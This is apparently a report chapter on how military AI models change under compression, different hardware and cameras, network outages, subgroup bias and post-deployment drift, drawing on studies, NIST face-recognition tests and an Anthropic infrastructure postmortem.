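Some flips would have happened without compression, because rounding and batch effects make even an unmodified model's output vary. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count the flips caused by restarting the software or changing the batch and attribute only the excess to quantisation. This seems the right way to report a flip rate, and a supplier who doesn't subtract this baseline may be blaming compression for ordinary noise.

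Comparing the two versions case by case doesn't require labelled images. Kotla and Gomez used this comparison to pick out unreliable cases. Where the two versions of one classifier gave very different probabilities, the 8-bit version was right only about 31% of the time, and the original about 70%. With two possible diagnoses, a strong disagreement usually means that exactly one version is right, so the two figures should add up to about 100%. For another of the four classifiers, the figures were 45% and 52%, so the disagreement was little help in deciding which version to believe. A drone is unlikely to have room for both versions, so the army would have to compare them before deployment, or afterwards on the images that reach the data centre.

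### A different chip

A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip. It can change how results are rounded by merging several operations into one, reordering additions or choosing whichever routine runs fastest on that chip.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how output varies with hardware in data centres. The study ran three language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 31% to 100% of questions produced text that differed between at least two of the GPU types. On a single type of GPU, differences in batching changed at most about 25% of the texts. These figures count every difference in the text, including those that leave the final answer unchanged.

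The percentages are so high because a long text gives rounding many chances to tip a near tie. If this happens at each token with probability p, the chance that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at 0.3% and a text of 300 tokens, the formula gives about 59%. When Cooper and colleagues estimated p from the gaps between the two best scores and the measured rounding shifts, the formula typically predicted about one and a half times the divergence they observed. They also found that the number of changed tokens shrinks only in proportion to the rounding error, so no level of precision short of exact agreement is completely safe.

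Part of the difference arises when software selects the routines. An automatic tuning program times several candidate routines on the machine and keeps the fastest. In a test of nine typical matrix sizes on three GPUs, the program chose the same routine on all three GPUs for only three of the sizes. A second search on one GPU gave a different choice for one of the nine. Compiling the same model twice for the same drone could therefore produce two slightly different programs.

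Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions for each size of matrix and used only arithmetic that a published standard defines to the last bit. This removed the differences in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and question set, and in the twelfth only one question still differed. They tested only Nvidia's data-centre processors, and the method cannot make an 8-bit drone model match a 16-bit original, because the weights differ. They also had a false alarm because one model's template inserts the current date into every prompt. When a test ran past midnight, up to 38% of the questions seemed to diverge because of the hardware.

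Converting a model to run on an edge device can also introduce faults. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes moving several damage detectors to two small computers. Most stayed within 1.3 points of their original scores, but one lost 3.24 points on one of the computers. The loss appeared in 16-bit form, before any 8-bit rounding. The engineers traced it to the one operation that distinguished this model from the others, but had not yet fixed it when they wrote the paper. Someone looking only at average scores might have blamed quantisation and accepted the loss.

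The waste detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) fared worse. Its 8-bit file was about a quarter of the original's size, but it ran more slowly and detected nothing. It still proposed boxes, but the score for every class of object was zero. The developers did not find the cause, but they did run the converted file and look at the results, which is the essential precaution. A second precaution is to compile the model on the device that will run it and then measure its accuracy again, as the engineers did in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a study of fruit detection.

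### A different camera

The model on the drone also receives different pictures. The camera's image signal processor corrects colour, removes noise and sharpens edges, and software usually compresses the file before the model receives the image.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room. One image classifier with fixed weights then labelled all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures it labelled at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Even two photographs taken a second apart by the same untouched phone could get different labels. In one case, the classifier labelled the first "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

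They then varied one thing at a time. Saving the same raw photographs in different file formats made the results inconsistent for about 10% of them, and processing the raw data with two different programs made 14% inconsistent. When they gave identical image files to five phones with different processors, only 0.64% of the results disagreed. They traced this disagreement to how the phones decoded JPEG files, since it disappeared with another format.

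This result, that processors hardly matter, seems to conflict with Cooper's because the two groups tested different tasks. A classifier makes only one choice per image, so a tiny rounding difference has one chance to matter, compared with hundreds in a language model. The army's drone detector is therefore likely to be sensitive mainly to the camera, while its language model in the data centre is likely to be sensitive to the chip.

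Training can reduce the sensitivity. Cidon and colleagues retrained the classifier to give similar outputs for photographs of the same object from two phones, which cut the inconsistent results between them from 7.2% to 3.9%. Ten photographs per class from the second phone were enough to cut them to 4.2%. The army could do the same with its drone's camera, but a later update to the camera's software could undo some of the benefit even if the model stayed the same.

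### Heat, power and late answers

A correct answer can come too late to be useful. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that its object detector for drones processed 65.4 images per second on a large Nvidia board for mobile machines and 24.3 on a small one, where it drew 11.4 of the available 15 watts. The paper gives 20 images per second as the usual minimum for flight below 30 km/h, which the small board exceeded by only 4.3.

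At 30 km/h, a drone moves about 34 centimetres between images at the smaller board's rate. Processors slow down when they overheat. If heat halved the rate, the drone would move nearly 70 centimetres between images and the detector would fall below the minimum rate. The speed test covered 1,000 images, or about 41 seconds of work after a short warm-up, so it could not show whether the board slows down after an hour in the sun. The fruit study recorded temperature and energy use along with speed, and drone tests need the same measurements over a whole flight.

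The rest of the system adds delay too. Goudemant's ship detector processed an average satellite scene in 5.6 seconds, but this excluded reading the images from the board's memory card, which took longer than processing them. In the cloud, the delay depends on the network and on how busy the servers are. An average hides this variation, so a requirement should limit slow responses, for example by requiring 99 in 100 answers to arrive within 60 milliseconds.

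### Mixed hardware in the cloud

Hardware in the data centre also varies. The AI company Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equal quality on all of them, but it fell short in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults, none of which involved a deliberate change to a model.

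The first was in routing. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August, meant to spread the load, sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some users had consistently poor answers while others noticed nothing.

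The second fault was a wrong setting on the Google chips, which occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third shows how precision and compilation can interact. The models computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug it had masked. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.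 Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake and partly because the test scores were noisy. User complaints led to the investigation, and privacy rules limited how far engineers could examine the relevant conversations. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually detailed and unflattering. Anthropic has since said it will test quality continuously on the servers its customers use. An army that checks its cloud model once, on one type of server, would be exposed to all three kinds of fault.

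A customer can sometimes check which version of a model produced an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs the same request through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares the tokens. Over 98% match if the provider is using the agreed model and settings, and larger or more frequent differences indicate that it is not. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Small changes of setting are harder to detect when the provider and customer use different GPUs, because the outputs then differ more even if the provider has changed nothing. The customer also needs the model's weights, which an army would have for its own model but not for most commercial ones.

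### One name, several components

Each combination of weights, precision, compiler, chip and camera is a separate configuration in Alenezi's sense. If the army uses two levels of precision, three types of chip and two cameras, it has up to 12 configurations of what its staff call the vehicle model. A test report for one configuration is evidence about the others but does not verify them.

Repeating every test 12 times would take a lot of work, and much of it would often be unnecessary, judging by the many conversions that lose less than a point or two. But the engineers in these studies could not have known in advance which conversion would halve a score or return nothing. A reasonable compromise is to test the original thoroughly, then run one shared set of images through every configuration and compare the results with the original's, image by image. The set should include images from every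 camera and every operating condition, because compression can do more harm in some conditions than in others. Each configuration also needs its own confidence threshold. Where the comparison shows many flips, the team should repeat the full tests.

### Dividing the work

With two versions in service, the army has to decide which tasks each one handles. The drone needs immediate answers to avoid obstacles and keep its camera on a truck, so those functions belong on board. Counting launchers across a region can wait, and it benefits from the larger model and other sources of images. In between, the small model often selects which images the large one receives.

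Goudemant and colleagues estimated the effect of four such filters on a satellite whose average scene is 1.3 gigabytes. They used the error rates of their 8-bit detector at the lower threshold, because a false alarm only wastes capacity, whereas the ground station cannot recover a missed vessel if it never receives the image.

| What the satellite sends | Volume | What happens to the vessels |
|---|---|---|
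| A short record of each detection | 9 bytes per detection | Missed vessels are lost, and nobody can check the others |
| A small picture around each detection | 3% of the scene | 83% arrive |
| Every image tile with at least one detection | 29% of the scene | 98% arrive, since a missed vessel often shares a tile with a detected one |
| The whole scene, with the background compressed | Depends on the compression | All arrive, but the missed ones in lower quality |

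The scenes showed busy harbours and coasts, and the savings would be larger over open sea. The second row shows a risk for an army. If the drone sends pictures of only 83 trucks in 100, and the large model recognises 95% of those, the system finds about 79. A better model in the data centre cannot raise that figure above 83, so engineers have to verify the two models together as well as separately.

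### When the link fails

Military network links fail often, sometimes because of deliberate interference. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, says that jamming, terrain or a satellite's position can cut a link for seconds to hours. It argues that engineers should treat the state of the network as part of the system's architecture and safety argument, because a sound answer that misses the commander's deadline has no operational value. The paper gives a research institute's position, not military doctrine, but the failures it describes follow from how networks work.

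Suppose the link drops while the drone is watching the convoy. Many common protocols assume a continuous connection and, as Sofia and colleagues point out, fail silently without one. The operator's screen may keep showing the large model's last answer, "two launchers", as though it were current. Meanwhile, the drone's small model runs on only its own camera and the weights and maps it had at last contact. It may now count one launcher without anyone on the ground knowing.

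In some networks, each radio stores messages and passes them on when a path appears. In others, any radio that holds a copy of an update can supply it, even if the original sender is out of reach. Both methods keep information moving, but they also deliver old information. If an answer arrives 40 minutes after the photograph and the convoy travels at 40 km/h, the launchers could be up to 27 kilometres from where they were photographed. Every answer therefore needs to include the time of the image and the version of the model, and the display has to show both.

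The army must also decide in advance what the drone may do alone. Ordinary safety engineering often stops a machine when it leaves the conditions its designers tested. Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence, stopping can itself be the failure, so a system should often continue in a reduced form. They also insist that people keep the decision to use lethal force, and that a drone must be able to abort its mission when it cannot reach anyone. They propose a fallback that engineers specify beforehand, limited in scope and cautious by default, which returns control to the operator as soon as the link or the model's confidence recovers. This is easier to accept for a drone that continues filming than for one that carries a weapon, because nobody can check the small model if it mistakes something for a launcher while the drone is operating alone.

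When the link returns, the data centre receives a backlog of images, and the large model may reclassify the drone's reported launcher as an ambulance after the operator has already acted on the first report. Sofia and colleagues describe switching a network between delivery on a deadline and delivery when possible as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the army can at least make the correction visible by marking the earlier report as superseded, and its test team can cut and restore the link at awkward moments to see what the operator's screen shows.

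## Where does bias come from, and how is it measured?

The test team is ready to pass one configuration of the army's vehicle model because it scores 94.2% on 10,000 test images, above the required 93%. Somebody then sorts the results by season.

| Images | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 9,500 | 9,120 | 96% |
| Snow | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,420 | 94.2% |

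The model is wrong on two in five snow images, but the overall score does not show this. A model that failed on every snow image would still score 91.2% overall.

Many people would not call a model's weakness over snow bias, because in public debate the word usually means unfairness to people. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines bias in military AI as a system's unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people or groups. Unfairness to people raises moral and legal questions that a weakness over snow does not, but testers measure both as gaps in performance between subgroups. The two also overlap, because a model that fails over snow puts people who live in snowy places at greater risk.

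### How bias gets in

Bias can enter when training images are collected. The army's crews flew mostly in good weather and collected thousands of summer images but only a few hundred of snow. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on air force systems, gives the extreme case of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. Too many examples of the wrong kind can also do harm. SIPRI suggests that if the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white-skinned ones, a system that learns from them may more readily identify black people as threats. Collecting more pictures of a group therefore helps only if they also show its members in ordinary life.

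Labelling also introduces errors. If the people who label the army's images overlook trucks half buried in snow, the model learns to treat such trucks as background. The same people probably labelled the test images, so the test scores the model as correct when it misses these trucks, and its true accuracy over snow may be below 60%.

People are harder still to label, because hostility isn't visible in an image. Developers therefore use proxies, which are indirect signs of what they want to detect. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), a summary of the SIPRI report by its own researchers, describes a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, although migrant workers also use them heavily. Similarly, groups of armed men may be hunting or celebrating. SIPRI adds that a system which uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians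 are present will overlook those without phones.

Training then favours whatever is common. Most training programs minimise the average error, and on a set with the same mix as the army's test, raising summer accuracy by about half a point would add 50 correct answers, as many as raising snow accuracy by ten points. Chance also affects which conditions a model handles badly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained 50 versions of an image-recognition model. All did well on the ordinary test, but their results varied widely on stress tests, and some that handled pixelated images did badly on high-contrast ones.

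The decision threshold can turn a small weakness in the model into a large gap in detection rates. The army's engineers choose the confidence level that best balances misses and false alarms over the whole test set, which is 95% summer. If the model gives trucks in snow lower confidence, this threshold rejects many that the model had partly recognised.

Compression can widen the gap because it can lower a model's confidence, as it did with Goudemant's ship detector. Suppose the vehicle model loses 0.10 of confidence everywhere and the detection threshold is 0.30. A summer truck that drops from 0.80 to 0.70 is still detected, but a truck in snow that drops from 0.35 to 0.25 is missed. Calibration can make this worse if the engineers set the number ranges with summer images and bright snow produces values outside them.

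Dutta and colleagues found that compressed language models change more answers on harder questions, which fits this account but is not direct evidence about vehicles in snow. A test team could easily miss the loss of accuracy in snow. If compression cut snow accuracy from 60% to 50%, the overall score would fall only from 94.2% to 93.7%, which looks like a normal effect of conversion and still meets the requirement.

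Bias can also appear after deployment, when the army uses the model somewhere its developers never intended or when the mix of conditions changes. In SIPRI's example, a long war increases the number of people with disabilities, so the training data no longer resemble the population. A system that keeps learning from its operators' choices may also pick up one operator's prejudices.

### How certain is the snow figure?

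The 60% is an estimate from a sample of 500 images, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so the true figure probably lies between 56% and 64%. For the 9,500 summer images, the margin is 0.4 points. If the crews had brought back 50 snow images, the margin would be about 14 points, and the range would be 46% to 74%.

Fifty images would still be enough to detect a gap of 36 points, but not to reliably detect a gap of 10 or show whether retraining had raised accuracy from 60% to 70%. These margins assume the images are independent. If all 500 come from five flights over one valley, with the same convoy in frame after frame, the army knows much less about accuracy in snow than it would from 500 independent images.

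Sorting images into finer groups makes the problem worse. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, day and night, two sensors and five types of vehicle give 240 combinations. Ten thousand images spread evenly would give about 42 per combination, but in practice some combinations, such as a launcher in snow at night, might have none. Testing so many groups also produces spurious gaps, since at the 95% level about 12 of the 240 would look abnormal by chance even if the model were equally good at all of them.

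Few teams have many images of rare conditions, so models handle those conditions badly and are hard to test on them. A team that moves 250 of its 500 snow test images into its training set will improve the model but have a less reliable estimate of how well it performs in snow.

### Misses, false alarms and faces

Accuracy combines two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of real targets that a model misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of everything else that it wrongly reports as a target. A false-negative or false-positive gap is the difference in that rate between groups, although testers often give a ratio instead. Which error endangers civilians depends on what the model is meant to detect. A false positive endangers the people in a lorry that the model mistakes for a launcher, while a false negative endangers civilians whom it fails to count near a military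 target.

Face recognition offers unusually detailed measurements of both gaps because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests algorithms on photographs it withholds from their developers. In a one-to-one comparison, the algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* defines a false negative as a failure to match two photographs of one person, and a false positive as a match between photographs of two different people.

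Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June 2026, gives results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics that dates from March 2023. The threshold was the same for everyone, with a nominal false-match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. These are the rates when the algorithm compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| Group | False matches |
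|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

Even the Polish rate is above the nominal rate, presumably because people of the same sex, age and country look more alike than people chosen at random. At a checkpoint using this threshold, an elderly Nigerian woman who borrowed another elderly Nigerian woman's identity card would have about a 1 in 72 chance of getting through.

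The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men, but the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. This algorithm would therefore meet a requirement that limited the gap to two points. Ratios suit rare errors much better, and NIST's page lists several for each algorithm, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's and by the average. For common errors, such as missing 4% of trucks in summer and 40% in snow, the difference in points shows more directly how many more trucks the army will miss in snow.

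The two kinds of error also have different causes. According to NIST, false negatives depend strongly on the photograph. A camera that under-exposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for very tall or short people, can create a gap between groups. The remedy is better photography. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good. NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and says that a group's scores can be too high if the training data contained too few of its members. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on training, not only on anatomy.

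Searching a gallery, such as a watch list, multiplies the chance of a false match. If the gallery has N people and each comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small.

This formula applies to algorithms that only compare the photographs one by one, and some algorithms do more than that. For those that follow the formula, Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger, and there are no false matches across groups. A thousand searches from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. The result depends on who is in the gallery and who gets searched, as well as on the algorithm.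 If an army filled its watch list mostly with local men, most false matches would involve local men, even if the algorithm were equally accurate for everyone.

Measured error rates in searches can also differ widely between demographic groups. For one algorithm in Grother's presentation, about 1 search in 16 for an East Asian woman returned a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for an eastern European man.

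The dispute over how typical such gaps are dates from 2019, when NIST published a study using 18.27 million photographs. It found higher false-match rates for women, East Asian and African people, and the very old and very young, with large variations between algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to the alarm that followed. It points out that in searches some of the most accurate algorithms had false-positive gaps so small that NIST called them "undetectable". This is a fair objection to a general claim that face recognition is biased, but it does not show that any particular product is unbiased. Grother says most algorithms in the current one-to-one tests still show demographic differences, and he repeats NIST's advice to "know your algorithm".

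Operating conditions affect the recognition of faces much as they affect the recognition of trucks. Grother shows that very small images, of 32 by 24 pixels, can make different people score as similar, and that turning the head raises both error rates. Tests that group people only by sex can hide differences that depend on age. In searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people, one algorithm generally recognised men more easily than women, but among people whose gallery photograph was ten years old and dated from their early teens, it missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females.

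False matches have had serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face-recognition errors, as of March 2026. It also reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, and banned some, because of false matches. Regulators noted more false matches in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. Such cases are not a measure of an algorithm's bias, because they also depend on the photographs, the choice of shops and what the staff or police did with a match.

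### Why a model cannot be fair in every sense

Testers usually cannot remove every gap between groups at once if the groups have different base rates (shares of real targets).

Suppose the vehicle model works in two districts with 1,000 vehicles each. In the district near the border, 500 of the vehicles are military, compared with 100 in the district around the market. In both districts, the model finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian ones, so there is no gap between the districts in false-negative or false-positive rates.

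| | Border | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 90 |
| False alerts | 50 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90% | 50% |

The same alert is right nine times in ten near the border and only half the time around the market. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied scores for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, showed in 2017 how these quantities constrain each other. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV the share of alerts that are correct. Then

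FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between two groups while PPV and FNR are the same, FPR must also differ, unless the model raises no false alerts or misses every real case. To make 90% of market alerts correct while finding 90% of the military vehicles there, the engineers would have to cut the market's FPR to 1.1%. A civilian driver near the border would then be nine times as likely to trigger a false alert as one near the market.

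Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, such a model cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in every group, the average score for real targets is the same across groups, and the average score for non-targets is the same across groups.

More data cannot remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Equal false-positive rates protect civilian drivers equally, while an equal share of correct alerts lets operators trust every alert equally. Where a false alert could get someone killed, protecting the drivers seems more important, but operators then need to know that half the alerts around the market are wrong.

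### Bias and the law of war

The law of war has no rule that mentions bias, but SIPRI's report argues that bias can lead an army to break three of its main rules. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify a target.

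False positives, such as classing a hunting party as fighters, mainly threaten distinction and the duty to verify, while failures to detect civilians mainly threaten proportionality. For example, 30 people might be outside a clinic, 10 of them in wheelchairs. A system trained on almost no images of wheelchair users might detect 19 of the 20 people on foot but only 2 of the 10 in wheelchairs. The commander would then weigh the attack against 21 civilians instead of 30. SIPRI sets aside failures to detect lawful targets, such as women fighters when the training images show only men, because they pose no humanitarian risk, but a test team would still want to know about them.

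An autonomous weapon can act on such an error immediately, while an advisory system does harm only if people act on its advice. The legal position also depends on whether the army could or should have anticipated the bias. Sorted test results matter here because an army that has seen a 36-point gap can hardly claim that the resulting errors were unforeseeable.

A separate rule against adverse distinction forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar traits. It clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners. Bruun and Bo report that it is less clear whether the rule applies to targeting, though some commentators think it does. They argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty, since the law already requires armies to minimise harm to civilians, but accept that states and experts have yet to work out what this would require in practice.

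The SIPRI report draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It can therefore show how bias could lead to unlawful harm, but not how often military systems make errors because of bias. A public test like NIST's, run on military systems, would provide much stronger evidence, but armies have obvious reasons to keep such results secret.

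At a United Nations event that SIPRI hosted with Germany in October 2025, Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will welcomed the report but put the danger more strongly. Acheson's *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. Suppose analysts marked 60 of every 100 groups of armed young men in the training data as fighters, and the model has no other information that distinguishes the groups. It will be right most often if it marks all 100 as fighters. If it reported a 60% probability instead, it would only replicate the analysts' judgement. Amplification is therefore a real risk, but it results partly from a design choice that engineers can change.

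### What the remedies cost

More snow images would help with the army's snow problem, but the crews can collect them only in winter and need vehicles of the right types, including the enemy's. Bruun and Bo also warn that making a data set reflect a local population more closely requires gathering more information about that population, which can mean more surveillance and less privacy for the civilians the data should protect.

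Stratified testing, which sets a minimum number of test images for each condition, prevents a large summer sample from hiding a small winter one. It is also expensive, because the army would need 120,000 images to have 500 for each of the 240 combinations. It makes more sense to set minimums for the conditions where errors would do most harm, and to state which combinations remain untested. The requirement also has to change from one average to a limit for each important condition.

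Novak's survey groups methods for reducing bias by whether developers transform the data before training, change the learning algorithm during it or adjust the finished model afterwards. Reweighting is a simple example. If there are 19 summer images for every snow image, counting each snow image 19 times as much during training gives the two seasons equal influence. The model may then memorise its few snow images instead of learning what trucks in snow have in common, and it may get worse in summer. Suppose accuracy rises to 72% over snow and falls to 94% in summer. The overall score drops from 94.2% to 92.9%, below the required 93%. But the reweighted model would be better for a unit that spends half its time over snow, with 83% accuracy instead of 78%.

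Separate thresholds avoid retraining. A lower threshold over snow would find more trucks there but raise more false alarms, and the system would have to recognise snow reliably. Doing the same for people would require a threshold for each ethnic group, sex and age band. The system would first have to classify everyone by these traits, making some errors, and many people would object to such sorting on principle. Grother instead suggests raising the threshold to control false positives and avoiding algorithms whose false-positive rates vary between groups. A higher common threshold reduces false matches for everyone but misses more genuine ones. Choosing an algorithm with more even false-positive rates avoids that drawback, if one is available, but the buyer has to test it on the relevant groups.

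If none of this closes the gap, the army can restrict the model's use. It could forbid using the model over snow, or use it there only to suggest places for a person to examine, though operators may trust the model too much. For autonomous weapons, where nobody may be able to check a target after launch, Bruun and Bo would limit use to situations that do not depend on judging human activity or characteristics, such as those involving clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. This would exclude many of the tasks armies want such weapons for, including finding fighters who wear no uniform, where the risk of misidentification is especially high.

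## Why does a model get worse after it is deployed?

The army accepts its vehicle model in September, with 94.2% accuracy on a test set of mostly summer images. By January its accuracy in the field is down to 78%, although the file on the drone is identical. Accuracy falls because something around the model has changed, such as the scenery, the camera, the other software, the operators or the enemy's behaviour. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast about the Pentagon's image-recognition programme Project Maven, describes drift as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use, but processing images does not change a frozen model.

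### What can change

Statisticians describe a model's surroundings with a joint distribution, P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y. Here x is an image and y is what it really shows, such as a truck or a launcher. The distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y | x) is the probability that each answer is correct for a given image. P(y) is how common each class of object is, and P(x | y) describes what objects of a given class look like. Novak lists three ways the data can come to differ from what the model learned.

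Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. When snow covers the ground, most images turn white, but the correct label for a picture of a truck is still "truck". The same kind of shift occurs if a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that takes grainier pictures.

Prior probability shift is a change in P(y) while the members of each class look the same as before. In flu season, for example, a larger share of the patients tested with a diagnostic model have flu. In the army's case, half of the 1,000 vehicles in the border district were military, and 90% of the model's alerts were correct. Suppose the enemy withdraws, and only 50 in 1,000 vehicles are now military. The model still detects 90% of them and still wrongly flags 10% of the civilian vehicles, so it gives 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Only 32% of its alerts are now correct, although its error rate for each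 class is unchanged.

The model's probabilities become wrong too, but engineers can correct them without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

An alert with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9:1. The base odds of a vehicle being military have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, so the corrected odds are 9:19, a probability of 0.32. The correction works only if military vehicles look as they did before and the army knows how many are left, which is often the number it is using the model to estimate.

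Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). No such correction can repair it, because the same input now has a different correct answer. If an army captures enemy tanks and puts them into service, an image correctly labelled "enemy" in spring may need the label "own side" in autumn. A bank's fraud detector could reasonably flag a sudden run of online orders from an elderly customer until the 2020 lockdowns made such orders ordinary.

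Stored data can go stale in a similar way, even in a system with no learned component. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Air Force Times cites preliminary findings, reported through unnamed sources, that US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI, and the Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared. If the findings are right, the intelligence had not been updated to show that the building was no longer part of the compound.

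Novak writes that all three kinds of change make a model perform worse. They often do, but a change in the inputs can also make it perform better. For example, the army's model would score 96% in a month without snow.

### How a subgroup gap turns into drift

The fall from 94.2% to 78% does not require any change in what the model can recognise. It is right on 96% of summer images and 60% of snow images, in September and January alike. If w is the share of images with snow, then

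accuracy = 96% × (1 − w) + 60% × w

| Share of images with snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 5% (the test set) | 94.2% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% (the winter season) | 78% |
| 100% | 60% |

The model drops below the required 93% once snow appears in more than 8.3% of images. Only 5% of the test images had snow, so the model passed because of the season in which the crews took their photographs.

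Each extra percentage point of snow in the mix lowers accuracy by 0.36 points because the subgroup gap is 36 points. If there were no gap, a change of mix would not affect accuracy. A rival model with 93.5% accuracy in both seasons would have scored lower than the army's model in September's test and more than 15 points higher in January. A buyer who compared only the overall September scores would have chosen the wrong model.

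This kind of drift can also reverse by itself. Accuracy recovers when the snow melts, and retraining the model in January on winter images alone might make it less accurate in July.

The formula also helps to separate causes. Suppose the army checks a sample of January's images by hand and measures 74% accuracy, not 78%. The change of mix explains 16.2 points of the fall, so the other 4 must come from a change in accuracy on summer-like scenes, snow scenes or both. If summer-like scenes still score 96%, accuracy over snow must have dropped from 60% to 52%, perhaps because the enemy has put white nets over its trucks. Training on more snow images from last winter would not help with the nets, because those images would not show them.

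### Changes within the system

A deployed model can get worse because the hardware it relies on wears out, even if its software stays the same. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, lists sensor degradation, actuator failure and material fatigue among the causes of drift. For example, a worn motor in the drone's camera mount would let the camera shake and blur the trucks in its images.

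Some faults are intermittent. In Hendrix's (2026) interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said that spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of another vessel. She told The Wire China, a news magazine, that boats with only one lens are more vulnerable than boats with several. Adding a second camera might therefore help more than improving the model.

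Changes to other software can be harder to notice. The National Academies chapter on air force systems warns that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. As Cidon's phone experiment showed, different image processing alone can change a classifier's answers. Engineers who update a camera to make its pictures look better to people may not know that a model depends on the old processing. If the army rents a model over a network, the vendor can also replace the model.

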